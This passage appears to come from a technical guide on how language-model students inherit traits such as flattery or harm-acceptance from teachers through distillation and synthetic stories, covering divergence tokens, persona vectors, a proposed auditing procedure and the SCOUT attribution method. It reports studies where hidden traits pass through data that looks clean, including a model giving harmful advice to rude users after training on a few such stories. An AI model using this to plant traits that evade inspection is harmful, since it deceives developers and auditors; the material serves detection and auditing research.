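The students of the two modified teachers still differed significantly, by 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite. For Qwen, almost all of the difference came from the harm-accepting teacher. The training text contained only the student's own words, so inspecting it can't rule out inheritance when the teacher's probabilities are part of the training.

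When the teachers did write the text, much of the effect depended on divergence tokens, as it does with number sequences. These tokens made up about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of training reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens did not reduce it. Having another model rewrite the answers changed the size of the gap but never removed it.

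A teacher's own score also doesn't reliably predict how much it will pass on to a student. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on synthetic documents to prefer bears, then trained students from them with on-policy distillation. Moving the statements about bears from the end of each document to the start left the teacher about as biased but substantially reduced transfer. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but also reduced transfer. Two equally flattering teachers may therefore affect their students differently, so a developer has to test transfer from the actual teacher.

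### Related traits and imitated styles

A student can inherit something other than the trait the developer set out to measure. Zhao and Zhong found that some other answer usually gained more than the teacher's own trait. In 508 of their 900 cases, at least one answer that gained more came from the same group of related traits as the teacher's. During training, students tended to move towards a whole group of similar traits before the differences within the group became clear.

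The developer should calculate the difference between the student and the control student for several vectors. For a flattering teacher, these might include agreeableness, warmth and effusiveness, along with an unrelated trait such as humour. If flattery rises by 0.2 and warmth by 0.6, reporting only the flattery result would be misleading.

Writing style is a poor substitute for these measurements. In a 2026 forum study, experimenters had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 1,000 requests while imitating one another, then trained three open models on the answers and asked these students who they were. The students' ordinary writing moved 10.6 percentage points towards the imitated model, as measured by a style classifier. But compared with students trained on the same teacher's normal writing, they claimed to be the imitated model only 0.3 points more often (95% interval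 -1.6 to 2.2). They still claimed to belong to their actual teacher's model family 17.7 points more often than students trained on human answers.

The last figure is hard to interpret because training on human answers also made the students less likely to name their original identity. Most conditions had only one training run, and one student, DeepSeek-V3.1, did shift towards claiming to be Claude when Gemini had imitated Claude. A model's claims about its identity are also different from a trait like flattery. Still, the study is a good reason not to infer inheritance from a familiar tone, since a student might sound like its teacher without flattering people, or flatter them in its own style.

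### The procedure for a corpus of stories

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used persona vectors and matched teachers to estimate what students inherit from a corpus of stories. *Story Imprinting* includes stories and neutral controls but measures only behaviour. Blank and colleagues compared teachers and students in activation space, but mainly for students trained on numbers. The following procedure combines methods that have worked separately, but nobody has validated the combination.

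1. **Choose the traits.** Write down the teacher's suspected trait, its close relatives and an unrelated trait before looking at any results. Add traits that the characters are supposed to have, such as honesty. Check how strongly the reference model already shows each one.
2. **Extract the vectors.** Use the reference model and run the usual checks. Because the training data is fiction, also test each vector on stories. Moskvoretskii and colleagues obtained vectors from fiction by giving a model a neutral scenario and some example stories to establish the persona. Between two and five examples worked better than one.
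3. **Generate and screen the stories.** Give both teachers the same prompts. If a story fails the quality filter, drop the other teacher's story for that prompt too, so that the topics stay matched. Score the stories by projection difference and have people read a sample.
4. **Train the students.** Make at least three independent pairs of datasets and train a student on each, with the same number of tokens and training steps.
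5. **Measure the activations.** Have the reference model and all the students read the same texts. Calculate each student's shift along every vector and subtract the average shift of the control students.
6. **Compare with behaviour.** Test all the models, including both teachers, in ordinary conversations that have nothing to do with stories. Judges should not know which model wrote which answer.

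If the screening in step 3 finds visible flattery in the flattering teacher's stories, the developer can train one pair of students on all the stories and another on only the stories from prompts where neither story was flagged. The difference between the results gives a rough idea of how much inheritance depends on flattery a reader could see. A third pair, trained with the same number of prompts removed at random, would serve as the control.

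Training on stories may also require more data than training on other documents. The mix of fiction in *Alignment Pretraining* may have helped less than other documents because so much of each story is about scenery, plot and other characters. A null result on ten thousand stories could mean that only a small fraction of the text was relevant.

### The teacher and its characters

The stories contain two possible sources of a persona: the model that wrote them and the characters in them. A flattering teacher could write about an AI that bluntly tells a customer his business plan will fail. To separate the two influences, the developer can vary them independently. Suppose both teachers write one set of stories about warm AI characters and another about blunt ones, with these shifts along the flattery vector:

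| Characters | Flattering teacher's student | Control teacher's student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, trustworthy AIs | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Blunt, trustworthy AIs | -0.1 | -0.3 | 0.2 |

Here the teacher's trait adds 0.2 whether the characters are warm or blunt, and warm characters add 0.6 compared with blunt ones, whichever teacher writes them. The student in the second row inherited some flattery but still flatters less than the reference model did. If the difference in that row were zero, the teacher's flattery would probably be reaching students through the characters it writes.

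*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026), a study of social bias, included both kinds of control. It found almost no shift from creative writing alone and a modest, diffuse shift from a misaligned teacher alone.

The characters probably influence the student's persona. In *Story Imprinting*, helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal quirks, and the assistant adopted the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. These characters were human, and AI characters did not produce significantly more transfer in preliminary tests. Trustworthy AI characters could therefore have a strong influence because they behave like helpful assistants, not because they are AIs.

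Narration, like dialogue, can pass on a trait. In another *Story Imprinting* experiment, characters gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language suggested that they enjoyed or disliked the work. After training on stories whose characters seemed to enjoy it, the assistant chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 66% of the time. The rate was 16% after stories whose characters seemed to dislike it, 43% after neutral stories, and 36% before training. Narration could therefore still pass on flattery after flattering lines of dialogue are deleted.

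One model wrote the dialogue for those stories, and another added the narration. A developer could borrow this method by having the control teacher write all the dialogue, then having each teacher add narration to a copy of it. Any remaining difference between the students could not come from the dialogue.

Persona vectors can help here too. Lu and colleagues computed separate directions for the roles a model plays and for its default Assistant. The developer could compute both directions for the teacher from its activations while it speaks as a story character and while it answers ordinary questions. If the student's shift, minus the control student's, matches the default direction better than the character direction, that suggests the shift came from the teacher's own persona. When the characters are trustworthy AIs, the two directions may be too similar to tell apart, and varying the characters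 is then the better test.

### When activations and behaviour disagree

Suppose the student has moved 0.2 further along the flattery vector than the control student, but its answers are no more flattering. The shift may be too small to change which answer is most likely, as with the Llama students that hardly changed until their teacher was severely affected. Or the vector may also represent warmth or a literary style. To distinguish these cases, the developer can compare the probabilities that the two students assign to saved flattering answers, and steer the reference model with the difference between their shifts. If neither test indicates flattery, the change in activations remains unexplained.

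A trait can also remain hidden until later training brings it out. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person moral reflections, written by another model, into about 10% of the documents used to pretrain a language model. The resulting model made safer choices in dilemmas about AI risk when its later chat training used answers in the same voice, but most of that benefit did not appear with ordinary chat answers. The researchers did not look for the values in the activations, so we can only guess whether a persona vector would have revealed them. A developer who plans further training should still repeat the behavioural tests afterwards.

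If the student flatters more but its activations haven't moved along the vector, the measurement usually missed something. The developer may have read the wrong layer or used a vector for a different form of flattery. The neutral prompts may also fail to trigger the behaviour. After GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a character giving harmful advice after an insult, it gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Activations from polite prompts alone could easily have looked normal. The trait may also not correspond to a single direction. Blank and colleagues found that traits poorly approximated by one steering vector didn't transfer, but given the conflicting results for prompted teachers, a developer can't safely assume that such traits won't transfer.

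If the student's behaviour has changed but its projection is flat, the developer should still report that the student inherited the behaviour, provided that the difference from the control students holds across runs and judges. If only the activations have changed, the developer should report a shift along a named vector, without saying that the student has become a flatterer.

### When the teacher's weights are closed

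If the teacher is available only through a commercial service, the developer can't read its activations, extract its persona vector or fit a map to the student's space. The developer can still run the service with a flattering system prompt and with a neutral one, collect stories from each, and train a student on each set. The developer can then measure the difference of 0.2 between the students without the teachers' activations.

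What the developer loses is the teacher's displacement of 1.0, so there is no basis for saying that the student inherited 20% of it. A fixed reader can score the text from both teachers, but those scores describe the writing and not the teachers' internal states. The report should give:

- the difference between the students on every vector, with its interval and the number of runs
- the behavioural scores of both teachers and all the students on the same questions
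- the fixed-reader scores of both sets of stories
- the name and version of the service, the dates of use and the system prompts
- a statement that the share in activation space is unknown

An auditor may have only the finished student and not know which model was its teacher. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed SCOUT, a method that picks the most likely teacher from a list of candidates using only the models' responses. It replaces each word with a part-of-speech tag and counts sequences of three to five tags, such as determiner, adjective, noun. It averages these counts over many prompts to build a profile of each candidate. SCOUT then drops the patterns that differ least between candidates and measures how far the student's responses are from each profile.

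Raw distances can mislead because some models write much like all the others. SCOUT therefore compares the student's distance from each model's profile with the other candidates' distances from that profile. Suppose the student is 0.30 from model A, while the other candidates average 0.40 from A with a standard deviation of 0.05. The student's score for A is (0.30 − 0.40) / 0.05 = −2. The student is closer to model B, at 0.25, but the other candidates average 0.27 from B with a standard deviation of 0.04, so the score for B is only −0.5. SCOUT picks A because its score is lower, but names no teacher if the gap between the best two scores is too small.

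Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve public models descended from students of DeepSeek-R1, most of which had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without new R1 text. SCOUT identified R1 for all twelve on each of four sets of prompts, and correctly did not identify it for the two models from before the R1 training. An older method, which compares a student with an earlier checkpoint, also identified R1 for all twelve on maths prompts when it had the right checkpoint, but for only three when the checkpoint came from after the R1 training. An auditor who uses the wrong reference model can therefore miss the teacher's influence.

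SCOUT can identify only models on its list, and if it identifies none, one of them may still have been the teacher. The forum study also suggests that imitation might weaken such evidence, although its classifier still matched the students' writing most closely to the actual writer in 35 of 36 conditions. More importantly, a match identifies the likely source of the training text but doesn't show whether the student's flattery came from that source. To find out, an auditor still has to train students on text from it, with and without the trait.
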